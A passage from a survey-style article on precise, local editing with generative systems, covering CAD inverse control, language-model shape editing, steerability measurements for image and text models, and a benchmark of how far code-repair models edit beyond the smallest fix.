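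The two versions can produce very different results. On a dresser, the version that protects vertices stretched the top row of drawers and left most of the others at their old height, while the version that protects parameter values thickened the whole frame. The vertex version also made the left half of the dresser much narrower than the right, partly because the right half had more vertices, so moving it counted as a larger change. A designer has no reason to care how many vertices a drawer has, so this side effect came from the measure rather than the designer's request.

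Cascaval and colleagues mostly tested speed, timing seven models that ranged from a camera mount with 20 vertices to a lamp whose program performs 29,033 arithmetic operations. For drags of ten vertices, solving six versions of the problem took 0.08 seconds on the mount, 4.66 seconds on the lamp, and between 0.69 and 1.89 seconds on the other five models. Drags that selected more than half of the vertices took up to 18.34 seconds. Compiling took up to 16.26 seconds, but the user waits for it only after changing the program. Solving is fast enough to try one drag after another, though on most of these models the shape would lag behind the mouse.

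They also watched a few experienced CAD users work with three models for an hour and a half. All the users found it much easier to create variations this way than with ordinary CAD tools or by editing the program. They rarely looked at more than two options unless both were wrong. When every option was wrong, comparing them showed the users almost at once how to change the drag. The users complained that they couldn't predict how a model would respond, and needed a few trial drags on each new model. The study was small and informal, and nobody counted how often the chosen result contained an unwanted change.

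### What other editors hold fixed

Sketch-n-Sketch, an editor for vector graphics (drawings stored as shapes and coordinates instead of pixels), handles ambiguity with rules instead of a gallery. *Semi-Automated SVG Programming via Direct Manipulation* (Hempel and Chugh, 2016) describes how dragging a shape changes numbers in the program while the mouse is still moving. The program's structure stays fixed during the drag. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, if several variables could produce the movement, heuristics decide which of them to change, and every other shape that uses the same variable changes too. The code editor highlights the affected variables, so the user can at least see what else she may be altering.

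She can also remove some of the ambiguity beforehand. To build a logo, Hempel and Chugh roughly place two lines over a rectangle, select a corner of the rectangle and the end of a line, and press the "Make Equal" button. The software rewrites the program so that both points use the same variables, and later drags can't separate them. In the table program, a user could similarly make the top and a shelf share one thickness variable, so a solver would have one fewer number to adjust.

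The CAD system of Cascaval and colleagues keeps both the program's structure and the number of vertices fixed. If a drag could add or remove vertices, "vertex 12" might be a different point afterwards, and its derivative would be meaningless. *DAG Amendment for Inverse Control of Parametric Shapes* (Michel and Boubekeur, 2021) relaxes the restriction on vertices. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of operations whose results never loop back. The method amends this graph so that the software can find the same piece of surface after a parameter changes, even if the mesh around it has been divided differently. It estimates derivatives by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how far the surface moves, so it requires no knowledge of what happens inside each operation.

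The user makes the edit with a brush stroke, which covers a region and so carries more information than a single point. The graph and the set of parameters it exposes stay fixed. Cascaval and colleagues point out that the method is fast when someone has already reduced a model to a few useful parameters, but that trying each parameter in turn takes too much computation when there are hundreds. Their own approach can handle hundreds of parameters but doesn't allow the mesh to change.

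*Direct Manipulation of Procedural Implicit Surfaces* (Riso, Michel and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to shapes defined by equations and let the user mark patches that should stay where they are. The solver treats a marked patch as one dragged by a distance of zero. The user can thus specify what to preserve, which can resolve an ambiguous drag. In the table example, pinning the underside of the top would select the thick slab. But the solver weighs the pin against the drag, so a pin is weaker than a lock.

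An edit can also add code to the program without changing any existing numbers. In Gonzalez and colleagues' modified version of OpenSCAD, moving a part changes the numbers that set its position or, where necessary, inserts a line of code that shifts it. An inserted line can move that part alone, even when other parts share the old numbers. Cascaval and colleagues object to CAD tools that work by adding operations, because the additions can break a model's symmetry and the user has to allow for them in every later change. After many such edits, the program no longer describes a sensible family of shapes.

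### Language models as editors of programs

A drag shows where a point should go but not why, while a written request such as "widen the chair" often gives the purpose without the distance. *ParSEL* (Ganeshan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the user describe the edit in words, then returns a slider that sets how far the edit goes.

They found that GPT-4, the language model they used, usually got the requested edit right but often missed the entailed ones. Asked to widen a chair's seat, it would scale the seat and leave the legs and back where they were. When it did notice that other parts had to change, it often chose the wrong kind or amount of change. So ParSEL takes only the first edit from the language model and computes the rest:

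1. The system stores which parts touch and which are symmetrical. When the seat widens, it finds the relations that no longer hold, such as the joint between the seat and a leg.
2. It lists possible edits to the leg, including shifting and scaling it. For each one, algebra software looks for a formula that restores the joint at every position of the slider. If the slider widens the seat by *x*, for example, each leg might move outwards by *x*/2.
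3. It chooses the edit that distorts the leg least and keeps the most symmetry. If that breaks another joint, the process continues from there until no relation is broken or every part has changed.

In effect, this defines an entailed change as one that restores a relation the requested edit has broken. The definition works only if the list of relations is right. Altering only the back legs, for instance, means breaking their symmetry with the front legs, and an algorithm that protects every relation would change all four. ParSEL therefore uses the language model again to decide from the request which symmetries to drop and whether a part should, for example, tilt instead of shift.

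Ganeshan and colleagues tested the system on 50 objects from 21 categories. People who compared the results greatly preferred the full system to one in which GPT-4 wrote the whole edit. GPT-4's edits sometimes pushed parts through each other. People also preferred the full system to a version that protected every relation. Current models probably miss fewer entailed changes than GPT-4 did, so the comparison with GPT-4 is mainly of historical interest. The algebra is still useful because it checks a joint across the slider's range, whereas a model may only make the joint look right at one setting.

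In *Proc3D* (2026), a language model writes the editable program, a graph of modelling operations, as well as the edits to it. The graphs are shorter than equivalent code for the modelling software Blender, and more of them run without error. With GPT-4o, an object took an average of 702 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a graph and 2,789 as Blender code, and 89% of the graphs ran without error, compared with 30% of the Blender code. With o3, a stronger model, the gap in error-free runs narrowed to 94% against 65%.

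The best-known figure from *Proc3D* is that local edits are more than 400 times faster than full regeneration. An edit takes 0.01 seconds, compared with 4 to 30 seconds for four systems that have to regenerate the object. However, the edit time is the same for all three language models tested, even though they take 9 to 47 seconds to write the initial graph, so it seems to cover only rebuilding the shape after a parameter has changed. This is the right figure for someone moving a slider, but someone who types "make the legs taller" must also wait for the language model to change the graph. The comparison with ParSEL has a similar flaw. *Proc3D* cites 30 to 500 seconds per edit for ParSEL, but ParSEL's slider also responds in real time once the system has worked out the edit.

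Neither figure measures how precise the edits are. *Proc3D* includes pictures of successful edits but no score for what else changed, and it reports the lack of a public benchmark for comparing 3D edits.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics*, used an AI system to collect and label 350 papers, published between 2024 and September 2026, on language models that operate graphics software and revise their work after seeing the result. The share of systems that revise by local patches, instead of or as well as starting again, rose from 50.0% to 83.0% over the period. People checked that the papers were relevant, but the AI system's own checks could not establish that each label was correct. The labels also describe how a system revises its work, not whether the revisions left the rest intact.

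CAD systems regenerated the whole program more often than scene-arrangement systems did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because one step in a CAD program often depends on earlier ones, while a chair in a scene can usually be moved without changing anything else. If so, the programs that describe a shape most precisely may also be the hardest to patch. They also describe ambiguity as an open problem, citing the request to "move the stars lower", which doesn't specify a distance.

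### How much local control a program gives

The case for editable programs is strong but limited. If a parameter doesn't change, neither does anything that depends only on that parameter, however often the software rebuilds the shape. Regenerating pixels or a mesh doesn't guarantee this, and Ganeshan and colleagues complain that neural networks trained to edit shapes directly often alter parts that should stay the same.

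But the program keeps changes local to a parameter, and one parameter can control many parts, as with the 80 windows that shared one height setting. Cascaval and colleagues show a chandelier on which the user widens one bulb and all the others widen with it. They present this as an advantage, which it is when the designer wants matching bulbs, but it also means the designer can't make a single bulb different by dragging it.

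Which changes to the result can be turned into changes to the program depends largely on how the program was written. *Proc3D* prints the code for a table whose legs hang down from a top at a fixed height, so increasing the leg height pushes the feet down and leaves the top where it was. The table looks the same as one whose legs stand on the floor, but dragging its top upwards could not lengthen the legs. *Proc3D* also adjusts the base of a chair as a whole, and that adjustment cannot shorten a single leg.

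Dragging can't make some changes. It can't turn a chandelier with five bulbs into one with six, because the number of bulbs is a whole number and has no derivative, so the user has to edit the program. The two-parameter table also can't tilt. If the user drags one corner of the upper surface up by 6 cm and pins the other three, the closest match raises the whole surface by 1.5 cm, which is wrong at every corner. Liu and colleagues describe the same limit for language models that edit through a fixed format, since they can make only the changes that the format can express. The tidy graphs in *Proc3D* come with a different limitation. Its training examples consist entirely of boxes, and even its tigers come out as assemblies of boxes.

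Having the right parameters isn't always enough, either. *ReparamCAD* (Kodnongbua, Jones and colleagues, 2023) observes that parametric models should be easy to explore but are hard to manipulate in practice, because they must obey unwritten constraints of meaning. For example, a program may allow a chair with its seat at shoulder height.

Users of Cascaval and colleagues' system were usually unsure what had happened when a program couldn't make the shape they wanted. The gallery is little help here, because its options converge when a drag has only one solution and also tend to converge when the shape is out of reach. Software could distinguish these cases by checking the first term of the formula, which falls to almost zero if the program can satisfy the drag and stays well above zero if it can't. It could then warn the user that the program needs a new parameter.

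The argument that programs reduce side effects is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The CAD and *Proc3D* tests mainly measured speed, and ParSEL's study compared versions of one system. The closest comparison is the test with eight room edits in the previous section, where rewriting one branch of a structured description disturbed far fewer objects than rewriting all of it. That supports structured editing over regeneration, although both methods worked on text, not on pixels or meshes.

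Language models make it easier to make changes that the program can't yet express, because a model can rewrite the program. But the model again risks altering something else as it does so. Sketch-n-Sketch's "Dig Hole" command suggests a safeguard. It restructures the code around the points a user has selected without changing the drawing, and the user changes a value only afterward. A language model could do the same for the chandelier by giving each bulb its own width, set to the old value. The software would check that the shape is still identical and then widen one bulb. Each such exception makes the program longer, which is the problem that stored edits with locators were meant to avoid.

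## Measuring missed goals, overshoot and side effects

A CAD program lists every vertex, so software can check whether an edit has moved anything else. Pictures generated from a prompt and essays rewritten by a model have no such list. To measure precision for these, researchers have to know what the user wanted and choose a way to measure the distance from it. Vafa and colleagues gave people a picture to reproduce, so the goal was known. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, scored texts on several attributes at once, which let them separate overshooting from side effects.

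### Two reasons for a disappointing result

Suppose the designer from the first section wants a picture of a lighthouse for her website. A perfect picture would be worth 10 points to her. The best one her image model could make is worth 9, but after several prompts she has one worth 5. The model's limited range accounts for one of the missing points. The other four are lost because she couldn't get the model to make the picture it was capable of making. Vafa and colleagues write this split as

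$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Here *r* gives the value of any picture to this user, and *h*(*m*, *r*) is the picture she ends up with when using model *m*. The best value among all possible pictures is *r*\*<sub>X</sub>, and the best value among the pictures the model can produce is *r*\*<sub>S</sub>.

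Studies of people using a model for a task usually record the sum of the two gaps, so they can't show which gap to reduce. But the steerability gap is misleading by itself. A model that always draws the same lighthouse has no steerability gap, since every user gets the best picture it can make, but it is useless to almost all of them.

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing the user's private goal and the best picture the model could make for that user. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by sampling a picture from the model, showing it to someone, and asking that person to reproduce it with the same model. The goal is then known, and the producibility gap is zero because the model has already made that picture. The steerability gap is therefore the distance between the goal and the person's result, as judged by other people.

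*ArtWhisperer* (2023) had earlier turned a similar task into a game. Players tried to match a target image with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and saw a similarity score after each prompt. The game fixed the random seed, the number that determines the noise from which a picture starts. Vafa and colleagues let the seed vary randomly in their main test, as it usually does in practice, so the same prompt could give different pictures.

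### How close people came

The figures here come from the March 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, Vafa and colleagues also conclude that all the models they tested were hard to steer.

They tested ten image models from 2022 to 2024, including DALL-E 2 and 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The 277 participants worked towards 554 goal images, with five prompts for each. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with the result if they had been trying to make the goal image. They rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and would have been very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%.

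Practice within a task helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74% for Photon-flash, which also had the highest similarity ratings.

Poor descriptions could explain this, so Vafa and colleagues also asked people whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image the model made from it. If a model follows its prompts, its image should usually fit them at least as well as the goal image does. But people chose the goal image for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts, so the participants' descriptions were often good enough, and the models didn't fully follow them.

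Some of the progress participants made may have been luck. With five tries, the best picture can't be worse than the first, even if a person learns nothing. To estimate this effect, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. The best of these blind attempts achieved 52% of the human improvement when GPT-4o had as many rewrites as the person, and 87% when it had 20.

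Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The instruction asked GPT-4o for "more detailed variations", and extra detail may improve a typical first prompt whatever the goal is. The control therefore doesn't isolate chance, but it still shows that much of the improvement didn't depend on looking at the result and correcting it, which is what steering is supposed to involve.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a similar task, in which refining prompts significantly improved the match to a target image. The two findings are compatible because a 62% success rate is above chance and can produce a significant average improvement across many users, even if more than a third of them finish no closer to the target than they began.

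Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and 62 participants then tried to get the same rewrite from the original. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one in five results, and the last headline was better than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. Participants were not allowed to use any word that appeared only in the goal headline. This rule stopped them from dictating the answer, but it also kept them from correcting the text in the most natural way, by naming the word they wanted, so the image results are the better guide to ordinary use.

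### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Each new prompt in this test generates an entirely new picture. If the designer likes the lighthouse but not the sky, rewording the description of the sky may also change the lighthouse, much as regeneration erased an artist's enlarged window in the procedural systems.

Vafa and colleagues tried an interface that keeps the current picture as a starting point. The user types one prompt, and the software suggests two variations of the result by slightly changing the numbers from which the model generates it. She picks a variation or keeps what she has, and the software suggests two more. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, determines how large the changes should be based on the round and whether she accepted the last suggestion. Someone who keeps refusing is probably close to her goal and needs smaller changes.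 Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, calls this method Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering.

In training, simulated users always chose the suggestion closest to the goal according to DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Five hundred people then tested the interface with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model from 2022. Some worked towards varied pictures and others towards geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

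| Method | Varied pictures: average gain | Varied pictures: last closer than first | Tile patterns: average gain | Tile patterns: last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing variations, trained | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The gain is the rise in DreamSim similarity from the first picture to the last. With training, the interface's gain is more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts, which is the basis for the claim that the interface more than doubles performance. The claim is about improvement after the first picture, not final similarity or satisfaction. The gain from rewriting prompts is also small and uncertain (0.025, with a standard error of 0.010), so the exact ratio means little.

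The conference abstract attributes the doubling to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. In the preprint, suggestions without that training produced only 1.6 and 1.8 times the gain from prompts, so the training was needed to more than double it.

Part of the advantage of choosing suggestions comes from the option to keep the current picture. A participant who rewrites prompts may make a good third picture and a bad fifth one, and the comparison counts the fifth. Someone choosing suggestions can keep the third. This is a real benefit of the interface, but a chat window with a "go back" button would provide some of it too. DreamSim both guided the training and scored the result, which may slightly favour the trained version.

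The interface doesn't make local edits either, because each suggestion changes the numbers that determine the whole picture. The sky and the lighthouse both shift a little. The test can't show whether the lighthouse stayed the same, because it reduces each result to one distance from the goal. A picture with the wrong sky and one with the right sky but an altered lighthouse could receive the same score.

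### Texts as points on four scales

Chang and colleagues address this by measuring several attributes separately. They used fixed formulas to score 8,303 passages from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses, then rescaled the scores so that the middle 95% ran from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | What the formula measures | Score at 0 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Length of sentences and words, as a US school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
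| Formality | Balance between parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | How long the text runs before words repeat too often | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Every text is then a point with four coordinates. Let *z*₀ be the original text, *z*\* the point the user asks for and *ẑ* the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

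$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$$

The error has a part that lies along the requested direction, from *z*₀ to *z*\*, and a part at right angles to it. Chang and colleagues mark these as parallel (∥) and perpendicular (⊥) components and scale them differently:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

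Miscalibration is the overshoot or shortfall relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the sideways movement relative to the model's total movement.

For example, take only reading difficulty and formality, and suppose a text starts at (0.3, 0.4). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the goal is (0.6, 0.4), which means going from school grade 5.8 to 8.9. The model returns a text at (0.7, 0.6), which is at grade 9.9 and noticeably more formal. It misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The overshoot of 0.1 is a third of the requested 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.33. The model moved the text by √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.447 in total. The unrequested change in formality was 0.2, so the orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.447 = 0.45.

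Other results for the same request show how the measures behave:

| Rewrite | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard and too formal | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Right difficulty, too formal | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Not hard enough, formality kept | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Hardly changed | (0.32, 0.41) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
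| Copied unchanged | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Chang and colleagues treat the orthogonality of a copied text as zero, because there is no movement to divide by. A model can therefore get a perfect score for side effects by doing nothing. The top two rows have the same side effect, but overshooting the difficulty makes the orthogonality look better, because the same sideways movement is a smaller share of a larger total movement. The almost untouched text has the same orthogonality as the first row, although its formality has barely changed. Because orthogonality is a proportion, it indicates how much damage a rewrite did only when combined with the other two measures.

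### What the models did with 2,048 requests

The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals. Every goal changed three of the four attributes and kept the fourth at its original level. The goals covered the possible combinations evenly rather than matching what people usually ask for, so "more formal but shorter" counted as much as the more common "more formal and longer". The prompts named the attributes in plain words, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and included a strongly worded instruction to change nothing else, even if the text sounded awkward as a result.

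The models came from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and the newest dated from April 2025. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better calibrated. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. Even the best median orthogonality, 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, corresponds to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction.

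Orthogonality can be high even when a model changes only requested attributes, so it would be wrong to conclude that 72% of the movement was in attributes that nobody had mentioned. Suppose a user asks for 0.3 more formality and 0.3 more length, and the model adds 0.6 of formality, no length, and changes nothing else. Its miscalibration is zero because it moved the requested distance along the diagonal between the two requests, but its orthogonality is 0.71. In the first section's terms, the model overshot one request and omitted the other, but it had no side effects of the usual kind. Every prompt requested three attributes, so uneven results like this probably account for a good part of the high orthogonality scores.

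Some of the unevenness may come from the scales. On the length scale, "much longer" means at least 700 extra words. A model asked to make a 200-word post much longer might reasonably double it, but that counts as only a slight increase. Chang and colleagues expected some miscalibration because a model can't know how large a change "much" means. But if length falls short while formality reaches its target, the text has moved in the wrong direction, so the misunderstanding also raises orthogonality.

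Better evidence of side effects comes from the requests that named reading difficulty but not formality. Chang and colleagues plotted how each text changed and found that Llama-3.3-70B tended to make easy, informal texts both harder to read and more formal. They also compared requests to change both attributes. The median steering error was 0.404 when the attributes had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions, for example when a text had to become harder to read but less formal. The largest models from the other families showed the same pattern.

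These changes leaned towards a combination that is common in published writing, and they were only slightly less common in larger models, which suggests a habit learned in training rather than random slips. The preservation instruction did not stop it. This does not necessarily mean the models lacked the skill, because Chang and colleagues found better rewrites when they sampled many for each request.

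### Whether the scales are independent

All this assumes that a writer can change one attribute without changing the others. If the formulas for difficulty and formality rise together whatever the writer does, the side effect belongs to the measuring method and not to the model. Chang and colleagues reply that each attribute can in theory be changed independently, and at first sight the formulas support them:

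$$\text{difficulty} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

$$\text{formality} = \frac{A - B + 100}{2}$$

*A* is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and *B* is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. The formulas have no quantity in common, but a writer can change syllables and parts of speech only by choosing different words, and each word affects both scores.

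In one of their examples, the request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The writer had said that he knew someone from high school, and Llama-3.1-8B changed this to "an acquaintance from high school". Replacing the verb with an article and a noun makes the text more formal, but "acquaintance" is also a long word. Over the whole passage, the average rose from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word, which raised the reading level by about seven school grades.

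After Chang and colleagues trained the model further on such requests, it also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The longer words raised the reading level by about 3.5 grades and the shorter sentences lowered it by 3.9, so the text became more formal and very slightly easier to read. Formality and reading difficulty can therefore be separated, at least in this passage, but the model had to shorten its sentences to offset the longer words.

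That creates a conflict between two ideas of a precise edit. Splitting every sentence can improve the orthogonality score by keeping the reading level steady, but it also alters far more of the text. Whether the shorter sentences count as an entailed change or a side effect depends on whether the writer cares more about the reading level or about keeping her own sentences.

In another case, the formula itself seems to be at fault. The trained model made a news story less formal by adding slang and filler, and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The difficulty score rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though few readers would find "totally getting roasted" harder to read than "thrust into the limelight".

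Chang and colleagues also checked whether the models had inherited the correlations from the original texts. They fitted a statistical model to rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted what the original text and the instruction could explain, and examined the remaining correlations. Many had the opposite sign from those in the originals, which suggests that the language model introduced its own rather than inheriting them. The scoring formulas could still link the scores, because a filler word would affect both even after the subtraction. The researchers describe the check as small-scale, and it covered only one model.

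They also compared the formulas with a language model's judgement by asking Llama-3.1-8B which of two versions was more formal, harder to read and so on. The model agreed with the formulas about the direction of change in 73% of cases for formality and difficulty, 67% for diversity and 84% for length. A word count should be a reliable measure of length, so some of the disagreement is probably the model's error. The agreement is high enough to show that the formulas measure something real, but too low to rely on them in individual cases.

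The formulas probably exaggerate the side effects somewhat, and the penalty for unusual combinations is partly due to the task being hard for anyone. Testing skilled human editors on the same task could show how much. If they also scored well above zero on orthogonality, their score would be a fairer target for a model than zero.

### Finer requests and combined requests

Other tests suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to these four formulas. *Beyond Steering* (2025) tested whether models could set a quality such as humour or persuasiveness to a chosen level, rather than just increase it. Simple prompts showed promise with one quality, but control was substantially worse when a text had to meet targets for two at once.

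This matters even for someone who wants to change only one thing. To make a speech funnier while keeping it as persuasive as before, a model has to meet two targets, one of which is the current level of persuasiveness. Each further property the user wants to preserve adds another target. A request that sounds simple can therefore be hard to meet, although a model that edits only a few lines will meet most of those targets by default.

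*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests control over language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of specificity. The broadest level specifies what to express, the next how to express it, and the finest how to put it into concrete words. For sentiment, the broadest request might ask for a positive review, the next for one with understated praise, and the finest for one that praises the soup by saying that nobody left any. The paper found that control often weakened at the finer levels.

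A finer specification leaves fewer acceptable answers, so some decline is expected. Because of this decline, a good score on broad requests is weak evidence of how well a model handles detailed ones. SteerEval measures whether the model expresses what the user specified, not whether it preserves an existing text, so it concerns omissions more than side effects.

The image models in this section date from 2022 to 2024, and the language models that Vafa, Chang and their colleagues tested are from April 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The contrast Chang and colleagues found between calibration and side effects may still hold, since it appeared across several model families and sizes, but someone would have to run the same test on current models to confirm that.

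### Changes too small for the scales

Scores for whole texts are best at detecting a general drift, such as an essay that becomes stiffer throughout. They are much worse at detecting single changes that matter. In the designer's contract, the model replaced "reasonable endeavours" with "best efforts", which holds her to a stricter legal duty. Both phrases consist of an adjective and a noun, so the formality score and the length stay the same. The new phrase has four fewer syllables, which in a contract of 1,000 words lowers the reading difficulty by 0.05 of a school grade, or about 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1. Lexical diversity would hardly change either, so the point that represents her contract stays almost exactly where it was.

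Measuring more attributes would help only if someone had thought to include legal obligation. To find a change like this, a tester has to compare the two texts word by word and know which differences the request called for. That is difficult with a rewritten essay, which can have many acceptable versions, but much easier with a program with a single known fault.

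## Testing code edits against a known smallest fix

One Python function in a set of repair tasks had a single off-by-one error in a boundary. Changing one line fixed it, and the function then passed all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 also fixed the error, but it deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests, but the one-line fix had passed them without any of this extra code.

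In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave this function to 20 models, five times each. The models whose answers all passed had identical test scores, but their median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

### Breaking functions that work

Zhu and colleagues knew the smallest fix for each fault because they had introduced the faults themselves. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each solution by fixed rules, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", reversing a sort or shifting a list index by one. They kept an altered function only if it failed its original tests.

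Undoing the change is therefore a repair known to work. Half of these repairs alter a single token (a keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark), and none touches more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines of code. Since the rest of the function was already correct, the repair requires almost no other changes, and nearly any that appear are side effects.

To measure the differences, Zhu and colleagues count the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. They divide by the length of the longer version to get a distance *d* between 0 and 1. If *C* is the broken function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's answer, the excess edit distance is

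$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose a broken function has 40 tokens and needs one of them replaced. The known repair has a distance of 1/40 = 0.025. If a model returns a 60-token function that differs from the broken one by 30 tokens, its distance is 30/60 = 0.5. The excess is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475.

Dividing by the length of the longer version makes the score level off for large additions. If the model replaces the faulty token and adds 40 others, its distance is 41/80, or 0.51. If it adds 120 others, the distance rises only to 121/160, or 0.76, although the reviewer has three times as much new code to read. The measure also ignores comments, so a model could delete all of the programmer's explanations without affecting its score.

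Added cognitive complexity measures how much harder the control flow is to follow. Branches and loops add points, and nested ones add more. An extra check at the top of a function typically adds one point, while the same check inside a loop adds two. Zhu and colleagues subtract the known repair's score from that of the model's answer. They report both measures only for answers that pass the tests, since a model that returned the broken function unchanged would otherwise look perfectly faithful.

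### High pass rates and large edits

The basic request was "Fix and complete my function", with no mention of keeping the rest. These are some of the results, with the figure for each model without extended reasoning first and the figure with it second:

| Model | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% / 91.2% | 0.070 / 0.075 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
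| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% / 89.8% | 0.101 / 0.094 | 0.25 / 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% / 85.8% | 0.129 / 0.145 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% / 82.3% | 0.299 / 0.299 | 0.79 / 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% / 76.3% | 0.275 / 0.265 | 1.22 / 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% / 72.3% | 0.327 / 0.395 | 1.56 / 2.31 |

GPT-5.5 fixed about four in five functions, but its excess was around four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. In a 100-token function with a one-token fault, an excess of 0.30 means about 43 unnecessary new tokens, and an excess of 0.07 means about 8.

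Zhu and colleagues treat edit fidelity as distinct from correctness, but their scores suggest that the two are closely related, at least on this task. The correlation between pass rate and excess is about −0.87 across all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models that fixed more functions generally made smaller edits. One likely reason is that the rest of each function was already correct, so rewriting it could only introduce errors.

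Models with similar pass rates can still differ widely in how much they edit beyond the smallest fix. Mistral Medium passed 80.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 without reasoning passed 80.8%, but Mistral Medium's excess was 0.132, less than half of GPT-5.5's.

The clearest differences are between developers. Every OpenAI model in the test, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, had an excess of about 0.30 or more, while every Claude model from Sonnet 3.7 onwards stayed at about 0.15 or below. Both companies make highly capable models, so the gap probably comes from how they train them. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company, but with reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger edits than Opus 4.6.

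Reasoning had mixed effects, as the table shows. GPT-5.5 made edits of the same size with and without reasoning, but wrote more complex code with it. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion. Adding one sentence that asked the models to keep the original code worked more consistently, reducing the excess in all 50 settings.

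### What the extra code does

Models made the largest rewrites when the fault was in a slice, an expression that cuts a section out of a list. They fixed 87% of these faults, but with an average excess of 0.353. Faults in list indexes (0.244) and sort order (0.239) came next, while a wrongly inverted condition led to the most added complexity. Zhu and colleagues think the cause is ambiguity. An off-by-one index can look like a sign that the author forgot about short lists, so the model adds code to handle those too. Only three of the 400 main tasks had a slice fault, so the figure for slices may depend on a few functions.

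To find out what the extra code was for, they collected 8,195 passing repairs from five models. About a third were no larger than the known repair, and 530 had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted those 530 into categories, which can overlap:

| Kind of over-editing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Asked to repair a check for numeric data, GPT-5.5 adds handling for JSON, lists and infinite values |
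| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaces a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saves processor readings as one array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 gives a plot extra lines, a legend and a grid |
| Fallback resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 adds a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

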